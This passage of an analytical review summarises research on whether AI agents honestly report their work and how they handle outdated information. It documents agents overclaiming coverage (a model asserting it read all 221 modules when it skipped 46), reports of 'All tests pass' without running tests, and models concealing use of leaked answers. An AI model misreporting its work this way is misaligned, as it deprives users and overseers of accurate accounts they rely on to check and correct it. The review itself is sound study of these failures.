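Agents that explicitly overclaimed what they had read missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules and that this was "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the only defect it missed.

Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim doesn't cause the misses, but it takes away the reader's reason to check the files the agent didn't read. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were hard to find. But their readers knew that the review was unfinished.

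Even a true claim to have read every file gives limited assurance, since agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, the runs that approved it restated the flawed step in its correct form. In those runs, the model also reported checking the argument line by line. It may have recognized a familiar proof and described the version it expected.

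### When subagents do the reading

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to use subagents for much of the work or not to use them at all. Each condition had 600 runs.

| Measure | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
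| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Across all runs, requiring subagents reduced the share of misleading reports by about a third, because more reviews were complete. The paper concludes that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. That fairly describes the incomplete runs, but a user can't tell in advance which runs will be incomplete.

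Delegation also makes it harder for the main agent to determine which files were read. If a subagent reads only 30 of its 40 files but reports reading them all, the main agent may repeat the claim without having seen the subagent's tool calls. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Why the trace settles the question

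"I read all 221 modules" is a statement of provenance, because it tells the reader which sources the review covered. Checking most statements of provenance requires outside evidence or an experiment, but checking this one requires only the agent's tool calls.

In runs without subagents, the agent had made all those tool calls itself. Before writing its report, it could have compared the list of files with the ones it had opened, so a lack of information can't explain the false claim. But the model may not have known the claim was false when it wrote it, because a model can generate a summary without checking its earlier tool calls.

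OverclaimBench doesn't measure intent, and its results fit several explanations. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound complete, if the grader sees only the final message. Training tasks may also have been easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. OpenAI has tried to reduce false claims by giving models impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work and still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Without a comparison version that skipped this training, these results can't show whether it helped.

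The benchmark also doesn't measure the age of sources. An agent could open all 519 planning documents, rely on an outdated one and still count as having touched every file. It also can't show which file shaped a conclusion, because a trace doesn't contain that information.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Two studies examined everyday work instead of constructed tasks. Both used SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers agreed to share from their work with coding agents on their own projects. Because the studies share a dataset, they are not independent evidence of how common false reports are.

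For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 500 sessions and obtained 435 usable work reports, at most one per session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the session records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. A claim was not labeled unfaithful merely because a test was missing.

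The rate per claim was lower. Yang and colleagues also built software that automatically compares reports with traces. Its published scores imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims in that test was unfaithful.

A separate sample contained 339 unfaithful claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 8.3% credited information or work to the wrong source, object or version, and just three claims gave the wrong origin for a piece of information. This low count doesn't show that source errors are rare, because users can only challenge errors they notice, and a program that still crashes is easier to notice than a wrong source.

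In one of these cases, the agent also relied on out-of-date information. It sent out a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to an older version of the software, and the new version had not started. To avoid the error, the agent needed to report which version the check covered, much as the purchasing agent has to say which day's exchange rate it used.

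After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied what reports leave out, using data from 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a usable log, the average report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a short report can't replace the log for someone investigating a mistake. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

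They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. This might mean that agents describe what they intended to do, but part of the pattern comes from how the study measures resemblance, which is by comparing sequences of action types, such as reading and writing. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. The report can therefore match the plan better than it matches the log only if the agent departed from the plan. For this reason, I treat the result as weak evidence that agents report their plans as if they had carried them out.

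Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's automated procedure, which relied on a model for about half of the claims, labeled 35.3% of claims as unsupported. When they checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model had labeled 67% of those claims as supported, while they accepted only 36%, so they draw no conclusion from the overall rate. The similarity between the 35.3% and the 37.2% in the other study means little, because one figure counts claims and the other counts reports. OverclaimBench avoids much of the labeling problem by using a program to determine which files the agent touched, so the judge only has to interpret the report's wording.

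The claims checked by hand are more informative. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another said it had sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no command to do so.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gives much lower rates of false reporting. An automated classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that all the compared models had attempted, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, the oldest model, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

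The contrast with OverclaimBench is clearest for Claude Fable 5, which explicitly overclaimed in 39% of its runs on that benchmark, while the classifier flagged 0.20% of its training episodes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses many others, and perhaps few training tasks require an agent to read hundreds of files. The low rate is useful for comparing Claude models with one another, but it doesn't mean that a user can trust 99.8% of reports on long reviews.

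In a separate audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to say a task was complete, successful or verified when it was not. It was broadly similar to recent models on other measures of misleading behavior, including leaving out important facts and failing to disclose careless work. The improvement may not help much, then, when an agent doesn't mention the files it left unread. Anthropic says the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of agents working together.

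The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test closer to OverclaimBench. Anthropic gave models a record of coding work with visible problems, such as failed tests, and asked them to summarize the work as if it were their own. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other versions. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose records in which the original model had misled the user.

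Another test in the June card examined whether models disclosed a source they should not have used. The models solved problems in an environment where answers could leak, for example through a restricted file. Even when the instructions asked models to report any leaked information, Mythos 5 failed to mention it in about 25% of the episodes where it had seen some. All the Claude models were less likely to mention using leaked information when the instructions described using it as cheating.

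But when a follow-up message asked specifically about the leak, the models admitted having seen it in the vast majority of cases. A buyer could likewise ask, "Which of the 240 quotations did you not open?" OverclaimBench did not include follow-up questions, so it doesn't show whether agents would answer truthfully.

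## Do models know when a learned or stored fact has expired?

A trace shows what an agent read during a task, but an agent can also use information it already had. If the purchasing agent writes "Unit price: $29.00" without opening the price list, the figure may come from the model's training data or from a note the agent saved weeks earlier. Both often lack a visible date, so the model would have to judge how old the price is and whether it is still correct in order to warn the buyer.

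### What a knowledge cutoff means

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current models. An agent running on a current model on 30 November 2026 has no training data from the last five months, so it needs a search or a file for information about that period.

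The cutoff is only the latest date a remembered fact could have, and the fact may come from a page written years earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the "training data cutoff", although both are January 2026 for that model.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how far a model's knowledge of a source can lag behind the model's stated cutoff. They defined the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches the model. For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts the text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

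Three older models were trained on a dataset with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their effective cutoff was also March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, but the model best matched Wikipedia versions from 2019.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes of this lag. New collections of web pages contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers' software for removing duplicates also misses near-identical versions, so a model may train on several old versions of an article and only one new one. The lag can therefore differ by subject. Cheng and colleagues imagine someone asking for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

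A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), it may do so by a few months, partly because some developers state a cutoff only for the main training data and later add users' ratings of answers. The model's release date is a safer upper limit on how recent its knowledge is.

### What models report about their own knowledge

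*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models know with what they claim to know. The study used 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one question, the model had to choose the right value from three or four options. Another question listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess.

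The accuracy figures exclude numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
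| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

Some correct answers were lucky guesses. If GPT-5 knew a share *k* of the facts and guessed the rest, then *k* + 0.27(1 − *k*) = 0.76, so *k* is about 67%. That is still far more than the 38% GPT-5 claimed to know. The same calculation gives Llama-3.3-70B about 22%, less than half of what it claimed.

Llama's errors are more dangerous for a buyer. Its accuracy fell to chance on figures from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know figures up to early 2023, and its stated cutoff is December 2023. The test covers exact figures, which may be rarer in training text than major news, so Llama may know more about other events of those years. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. None of the models tested is a current frontier model, and newer ones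 may judge their own knowledge better.

A model can also misreport where an answer came from. GPT-5 responded that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, $55.51, as a guess. Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if the date were just before each event, which changed how it described its answers but did not remove the knowledge behind them. Its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

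Including a date in the question can still help when a model has learned two versions of a fact. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four open models of up to eight billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head of state or chief executive. In 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name, it preferred the older one unless the question included a date. A prefix such as "As of 2024" recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. The researchers counted only conflicts where a dated question could bring out the newer name, so the prefix would fix a smaller share of outdated answers in general.

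A model's internal activations may indicate that a fact is outdated even when its answer doesn't. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about office-holders and owners, which change over time. One question was who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, it rated the changed one as more likely to have changed 80% to 93% of the time. Methods based on the model's uncertainty did little better than chance, so a model can sound equally sure of a current fact and an outdated one.

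A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training, so the classifier probably picks up signs that a change is likely. These include how often the post has had a new holder in the past, although that history alone predicted less well than the classifier did. The classifier also worked better for facts that often appear with dates in a large public training dataset. In a simulation where 20% of answers could be checked, it found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for a measure of uncertainty. A developer could use it to trigger a search, but it needs access to the model's activations, and the largest model in the study had nine billion parameters.

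### When a new event cancels an old note

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems notice that a later event has invalidated a note from an earlier conversation, even when the user doesn't say the note is out of date. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they say they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. They don't mention the commute, but a cycling route would now be bad advice.

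The test has 400 cases, with the two relevant conversations placed among unrelated ones in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. Each case comes with three questions:

1. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
2. A misleading question asks for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
3. A practical question asks for this week's commute plan and mentions neither the bike nor the injury.

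The table averages the scores for two types of case. In one, both conversations concern the same fact, such as the user's home city. In the other, a change in one fact indirectly affects another, as the injury affects the commute.

| System | Direct | Misleading | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
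| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The misleading questions were by far the hardest for the plain models. Gemini-3.1-pro usually recognized the change when asked about it but accepted the outdated assumption in most of the misleading questions. Buyers' requests often contain such assumptions. For example, a buyer who writes "Order 400 at the October price" assumes that the price still holds and doesn't ask the agent to check.

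There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. The judge was another Gemini model, which may have favored Gemini-3.1-pro, although it agreed with people on 95.8% of judgments. Some cases are also debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, which counts in the test as evidence that they have moved. But the user could be on holiday, so a careful assistant would ask whether they had moved.

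Failing to find the new information explains only some of the errors. LightMem, which stores and retrieves notes, found the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but it still failed 56% of the questions where it had that evidence. When LightMem saved a new note, it rarely connected it to the old one. An old note was among the new note's three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

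CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, makes that connection when new information arrives. A model reviews the old notes that the information might affect and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. For the injury, this means checking notes about travel as well as health. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. GPT-4o-mini's score on practical questions was still only 37.5%, well below Gemini-3.1-pro's, so an accurate label on a note did not ensure that the model planned around it.

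### When the old and new values are both stored

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) examines a simpler problem, in which the new value is stated explicitly and the system must choose it over the old one. In the paper's example, a memory contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the system is asked which team he plays for now. A similarity search matches both statements about equally well because both name Sagan.

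The benchmark has 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. On the 468 that Murshed set aside for testing, a similarity search put an outdated statement first 53% of the time. Taking the two closest matches and putting the newer one first raised the share of facts with a current statement first from 46% to 93%.

But the model that writes the answer receives several statements, and the older ones can mislead it. Murshed gave two models the top five results, with and without the year of each statement. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

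| Stored statements shown | Qwen2.5-14B, no year | Qwen2.5-14B, with year | GLM-4.6, no year | GLM-4.6, with year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar first | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| Newer of the top two first | 32.9% | 95.7% | 67.7% | 94.4% |
| Subject matched, newest first, old versions kept | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Subject matched, newest first, old versions removed | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

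The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because the top statement was the same for every question. Keeping the old versions lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by nearly 66 percentage points when the statements had no years, but adding years eliminated the gap. Qwen probably tended to choose whichever statement came later in the list, since reversing the order made the second method better than plain similarity search instead of worse.

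These conditions favored dates because every statement had the correct year the fact became true, and the newest statement was always the current one. The date a statement was saved or fetched would have been less useful if old information could arrive late.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes answer with an obsolete fact even when they are told which statements are newer. The researchers gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when they saw the newest relevant statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the relevant one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the obsolete value.

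One obsolete statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. Beaumarchais did write the play, so the models may have preferred what they learned in training over an invented update. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this preference from a general tendency to favor old information. Murshed's updates were real, which may partly explain why the years worked so well there. A year may also be a clearer signal than a statement number. For the purchasing agent, the risk would be highest when a new value looks implausible, such as a price that is half the supplier's previous one.

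Having the model compare versions in a separate step can help. On the same benchmark, Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, had a model list every stored answer to the question with its number, then had either a model or ordinary code select the newest. Accuracy rose from 67% to 76% with a model selecting and to 78% with code, so most of the gain came from writing out the versions. The method did not help on 45 questions about chat histories with real timestamps, where it got 26 right and the direct approach got 29.

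### Marking a fact as superseded

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, removes the old version before the model sees it. The system, MemStrata, splits a simple statement into a subject, a relation and a value. In a configuration file, these might be the session timeout, "is set to" and 1,800 seconds. When a new statement arrives, the system follows a fixed rule:

1. If no active entry has the same subject and relation, it stores the statement as a new fact.
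2. If an active entry has the same subject, relation and value, it treats the statement as a repeat.
3. If the subject and relation match but the value differs, it closes the old entry with an end date, links it to its replacement and opens a new entry.

The old value stays in a ledger that stores when a fact was true separately from when the system recorded it, but normal searches return only active entries. Similarity alone could not have distinguished contradictions from restatements. In 98 labeled pairs, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original than restatements were, because changing a number, such as 1,800 to 3,600, alters less text than rewording a sentence.

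Yadav tested the rule on four kinds of software change, with 20 to 30 cases each. When the model had to answer, ordinary RAG gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases. With the rule, this happened in only one case across all four tests. But Yadav is affiliated with MemStrata's developer, and the test statements followed templates that were easy to parse. On messier text, the system extracted only about 44% of the facts correctly. When the rule can't identify a fact's subject and relation, it leaves both the old and new versions active.

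An earlier version of the benchmark labeled old statements "[OUTDATED]". When Yadav removed the labels, the accuracy of a RAG system that used a model to reorder its search results fell by 14 points. In the main text, Yadav calls this the largest drop, but the appendix lists a drop of 18 points for another baseline. MemStrata lost only four points. Yadav considers the labels a flaw in the test because the other systems could get the answer from them. The result is also encouraging for people who maintain data for agents, since it suggests that a short label beside an old fact can prevent many errors.

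However, somebody has to know that a fact is outdated before they can label it. A date requires no such knowledge, because the person or program that saves the fact can add it at once. It should be in the text that the model will read, next to the value, and say what it refers to:

> Filter cartridges, unit price: $29.00, from the supplier's price list dated 1 October 2026. Saved 5 October 2026.

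"Current price: $29.00" would be worse than no label, since the word "current" would remain after the price had changed. If a December list gives $32.00, the storage system can add the second kind of label:

> Superseded by $32.00, from the supplier's price list dated 1 December 2026.

The absence of this line doesn't prove that the stored list is current, because perhaps nobody saved the supplier's new one. The database entry for the Minab school had the same problem.

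### Should the model or the storage system keep track?

Storage systems are better suited to explicit replacements. A fixed rule gives the same result each time, and a person can check why the October price is no longer active. The model also doesn't have to compare both versions for every question. Murshed recommends removing old versions from the results when space is limited, dates are unreliable or the system doesn't return dates. Otherwise, showing the dates to the model works about as well and adds almost no overhead.

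To apply the rule, a system has to identify which statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's tests, one method that searched for the subject's full name ranked the right statement first 97% of the time. This fell to 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The same failure could occur if a supplier lists a cartridge by its product code and a clerk records it by description.

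It also needs the right date. If a colleague uploads the supplier's August price list on 20 November, a system that keeps whatever arrived last would replace the October price with an older one. Comparing the dates on the lists would avoid this, but the MemStrata tests used order of arrival as a substitute for time. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more cautious system for memory shared by several agents. Compared with keeping the last entry, it reduced wrong overwrites by 68% on one test and 45% on another, but left more conflicts undecided.

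When an agent can't tell which of two conflicting reports is right, it should leave the conflict undecided. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which two reports put an object in different places, with nothing to show which report was newer or more reliable. A system that kept only the last report gave one confident answer, which was right only by chance. A system that recorded both could flag the disagreement every time until later evidence settled it. Models are not yet good at asking the user to resolve such conflicts. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models on conflicting stored memories with no way to tell which was right, and asking for clarification was their main weakness.

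No simple rule will connect a broken leg with a cycling commute, because the two statements share neither a subject nor a relation. Connecting them takes a model, which should preferably check stored facts when the new statement arrives, as in CUPMEM, because a later question may not hint that anything has changed. But a model that can edit the memory can also damage it. In one of Murshed's tests, a smaller model deleted facts that the new statement had not mentioned, and searches afterwards returned no version of 13% of the facts. It is safer to have the model mark old entries as doubtful without changing or deleting them, and an auditor may also need the originals.

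The labels must then reach the model that answers. Graphiti, one of the memory systems Murshed tested, correctly labeled most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the labels. It ranked a current statement first for only 35% of 150 questions. When Murshed made the search use the labels, this rose to 83%, and the share of correct answers from a model given the search results rose from 59% to 89%.

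A fact learned in training has no entry that can be dated or retired. The software around the agent can supply the developer's stated training cutoff, which is more reliable than asking the model, but the cutoff gives only a rough estimate of the latest date the fact could come from. If the purchasing agent can't open the price list, it could write "$29.00, recalled from training data that end in June 2026; not checked against a price list".

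## Why age alone does not show whether live data still hold

Unlike a fact that a model learned in training, the purchasing agent's stock count and price list have dates. The count is six hours old and the list is sixty days old. If warehouse staff take cartridges every day and the supplier changes its prices about twice a year, the count is more likely to be wrong, although a buyer who sees both dates will probably worry about the price.

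### How quickly different figures expire

Suppose a value changes at random moments but at a constant average rate. The chance that it has not changed after time *t* is:

> P(unchanged) = exp(−t / m)

Here *m* is the average time between changes. The table assumes twelve hours for the stock count and 180 days for the price.

| Input | Age | Average time between changes | Chance it still holds | Age at which the chance falls to 90% |
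|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count | 6 hours | 12 hours | 61% | 76 minutes |
| Price | 60 days | 180 days | 72% | 19 days |

The price list would have to be 90 days old to be as doubtful as the six-hour-old count. The order depends on both the count and the prices. If they change independently, the chance that both still hold is exp(−6/12 − 60/180), or about 43%.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, includes a 2007 version of the formula under the name "currency". That version requires a recorded age for each value and a suitable rate of decline for each kind of data.

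Only some changes matter to the buyer. In the purchase order, a price rise of more than 5% needs a manager's approval. If only a third of price changes are that large, one happens every 540 days on average, and the chance that none has happened in sixty days is 89%. An agent that gives a probability therefore has to say which kind of change it means.

A large set of records can also contain many errors even when each record is probably right. Suppose a building changes use once every fifty years on average. A ten-year-old entry in a target database would then have an 82% chance of being right, but about 180 of 1,000 such entries would be wrong.

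### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment. If the warehouse staff work only from 06:00 to 18:00 and still change the count twice a day on average, the 04:00 count is reliable until 06:00, but by 10:00 the chance that it still holds has fallen to 51%. If the supplier issues new lists only on the first day of each quarter, the October list is reliable for all of November but doubtful on 1 January.

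Many facts also become more stable the longer they last. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports this pattern in all six groups of Wikipedia facts for which the researchers fitted a rate, and in nine of ten groups of simulated medical records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on a fixed schedule. Assuming a constant rate of change would greatly overstate the chance that a fact that has lasted ten years will change. Part of the pattern may come from mixing stable and unstable facts in one group, since the unstable ones change early and leave the stable ones behind.

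An observation date doesn't show how long a value had been stable before it was recorded. The $29.00 price on the supplier's October list is probably safer to rely on if the supplier had already charged it for three years than if it had introduced it in September, but the observation would be sixty days old in either case.

The average time between changes is also hard to estimate. If the supplier changed its price four times in 720 days, the estimated average is 180 days, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 660 days. The chance that the October price still holds could therefore be from 43% to 91%. An agent that has seen only one price list can't estimate the average at all.

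### Calibration about staleness

An agent is calibrated about staleness if about 70% of the values it calls 70% likely to be current really are current. To test this, researchers would collect many such estimates and look up the true value at the time of each one.

Calibration alone would not make the estimates useful. Suppose an agent handled equal numbers of stock counts and prices like those in the table and gave each one a 66% chance of still being correct. It would be well calibrated overall, but the buyer couldn't tell which figure to check first. A good test would also reward an agent for giving lower chances to values that turn out to be stale.

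No published evaluation appears to score agents on this, or on whether they date their sources correctly. Onweller and colleagues didn't check whether the cited pages were out of date, and Chao and colleagues didn't ask systems how likely a stored memory was to be current. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives an example of a wrong date, but for an event rather than a source. An AI-written report said that the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, while the page it cited put the closure on 3 November.

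### When a new lookup returns an old page

The closest work measures the actual age of agents' answers, not the age the agents report. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the web search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to developers. Every 45 minutes for about three days, they asked each service for the current value of eight public data feeds, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain, and compared the answers with their own log. On most feeds, Google's typical answer was almost current, while OpenAI's was about an hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven.

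The delays occur because services keep copies of the pages they fetch and reuse them, sometimes to answer other customers' questions. Websites can send instructions that limit this reuse, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored them. An eleven-hour delay hardly matters for a price list that changes twice a year, but it would make a stock count nearly useless.

Only Anthropic's service told developers when it had fetched a page, and none showed this to the end user. An agent can therefore write "fetched just now" after a real tool call and still be using yesterday's page. Even a new download doesn't guarantee a current answer. After Chen and colleagues changed a test page, OpenAI's service downloaded the new version but still gave the old content in about 60% of its follow-up answers. The researchers suspect that the service answers from its stored copy and saves the new download for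 the next question, but they can't see inside it to confirm this.

In one failure, Google's service could not load a US Geological Survey earthquake feed, but its model still gave timestamps that the feed had never contained. They matched the time of the question except for the year, which was two to four years too early.

These results describe a few months in late 2026 and mostly smaller models, and Anthropic changed how it handled some pages during the study.

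### Refreshing the data that change fastest

Companies create similar delays in their own systems. They cache data from slow databases, and they calculate summaries in advance, such as each department's total spending. These copies can go stale even when the original database is correct.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) presents a test for this problem. A program simulates a company that manages software licenses. The program logs each hire, license transfer, price change and contract renewal in a ledger, which the researchers can use to calculate the correct answer to a question as of any date. An agent answers 180 questions, partly from copies of the data. An answer is a freshness error if it is wrong now but was right when the system last copied the data. It is a reasoning error if it was right at neither time.

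The system normally refreshes its copies of user records and license assignments daily, prices weekly, and contract terms every 30 days. The researchers compared it with a version that never refreshed anything. The table shows the results for questions asked 28 days after the system first built its copies.

| Data | Age with refreshing | Freshness errors | Age without refreshing | Freshness errors |
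|---|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 29 days | 15 |
| License assignments | 1 day | 0 | 29 days | 10 |
| Prices | 5 days | 4 | 29 days | 20 |
| Contract terms | 29 days | 0 | 29 days | 0 |

In the refreshed system, the contract terms were the oldest data and caused no errors, while prices less than a week old caused all four. Contracts seldom changed: only 27 of the ledger's 56,370 events were renewals. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. This product equals *t*/*m* in the formula above just before a copy is refreshed. They recommend basing refresh intervals on measured rates of change instead of on how important the data seem.

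They also found that "cache age", the time since the system first built its copies, did not predict errors while refreshing was on. There were seven errors when the cache was one day old and four when it was 14 or 28 days old. The age of each value still mattered, as the version without refreshing shows. An agent that reported the cache's build date would give the buyer another misleading date.

A counter of expired entries read zero whether or not the system refreshed its data. The system had renewed every entry in time when refreshing was on, but had skipped the check for expired entries when it was off. A "no expired data" notice is therefore reassuring only if the system has run the check.

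The gap between four and 45 errors is large, but it comes from one model and one system using simulated data. The benchmark may also miss some stale answers. Without refreshing, the agent answered 51 fewer questions correctly, but freshness errors rose by only 41. Some of the other ten answers may have combined old prices with current usage figures. Such an answer could be wrong for both the old date and the current one, and the benchmark would then count it as a reasoning error. A purchase order also combines inputs of different ages.

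Refreshing always worked in the simulation because the original databases were always correct, which a real company's may not be.

### Do agents notice that time has passed?

A buyer might ask an agent for the stock count at 10:00 and return to the same conversation at 16:00 to place the order. The agent should then look up the count again, but it might instead reuse the one already in its context.

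Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025, not the *Dated Data* team) tested 18 models on this choice in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They wrote and generated 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a question that depended on the result. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer directly.

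The score is the average of how often a model checked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. Choosing at random would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

Timestamps made most models look things up more often in both kinds of case, when the models should have become more selective. Models also made more lookups in longer conversations, so they may have judged time partly by the number of messages. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

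A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Further training on part of the dataset greatly improved small open models, which suggests that models can learn the skill.

The test measures agreement with people, who may misjudge how quickly things change. Cheng and colleagues also left out the 46% of cases in which people were unsure, and the models they tested are now well behind the best ones.

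Newer models can still miss a change. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), agents booked clinic appointments in a simulated workplace. After the agent read a session's location, the software changed the location without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly when the confirmation page gave no extra information, two when the page reminded it to check and linked to the record, and 15 when the page also showed the current location.

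In a second task, an insurance policy's limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 rechecked the policy on its own and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right on its own and nine when the page showed the current policy. Opus may have done much better here than in the clinic task because the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions had no such hint. The samples are small, but the clinic result suggests that developers should show an agent the current value just before it acts, because a link may not be enough.

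*STT-Arena* (2026), another test of agents in changing environments, also lists acting on an outdated state as one of the main failures. In one case, a model kept retrying a route that had become blocked.

### Changes between the decision and the action

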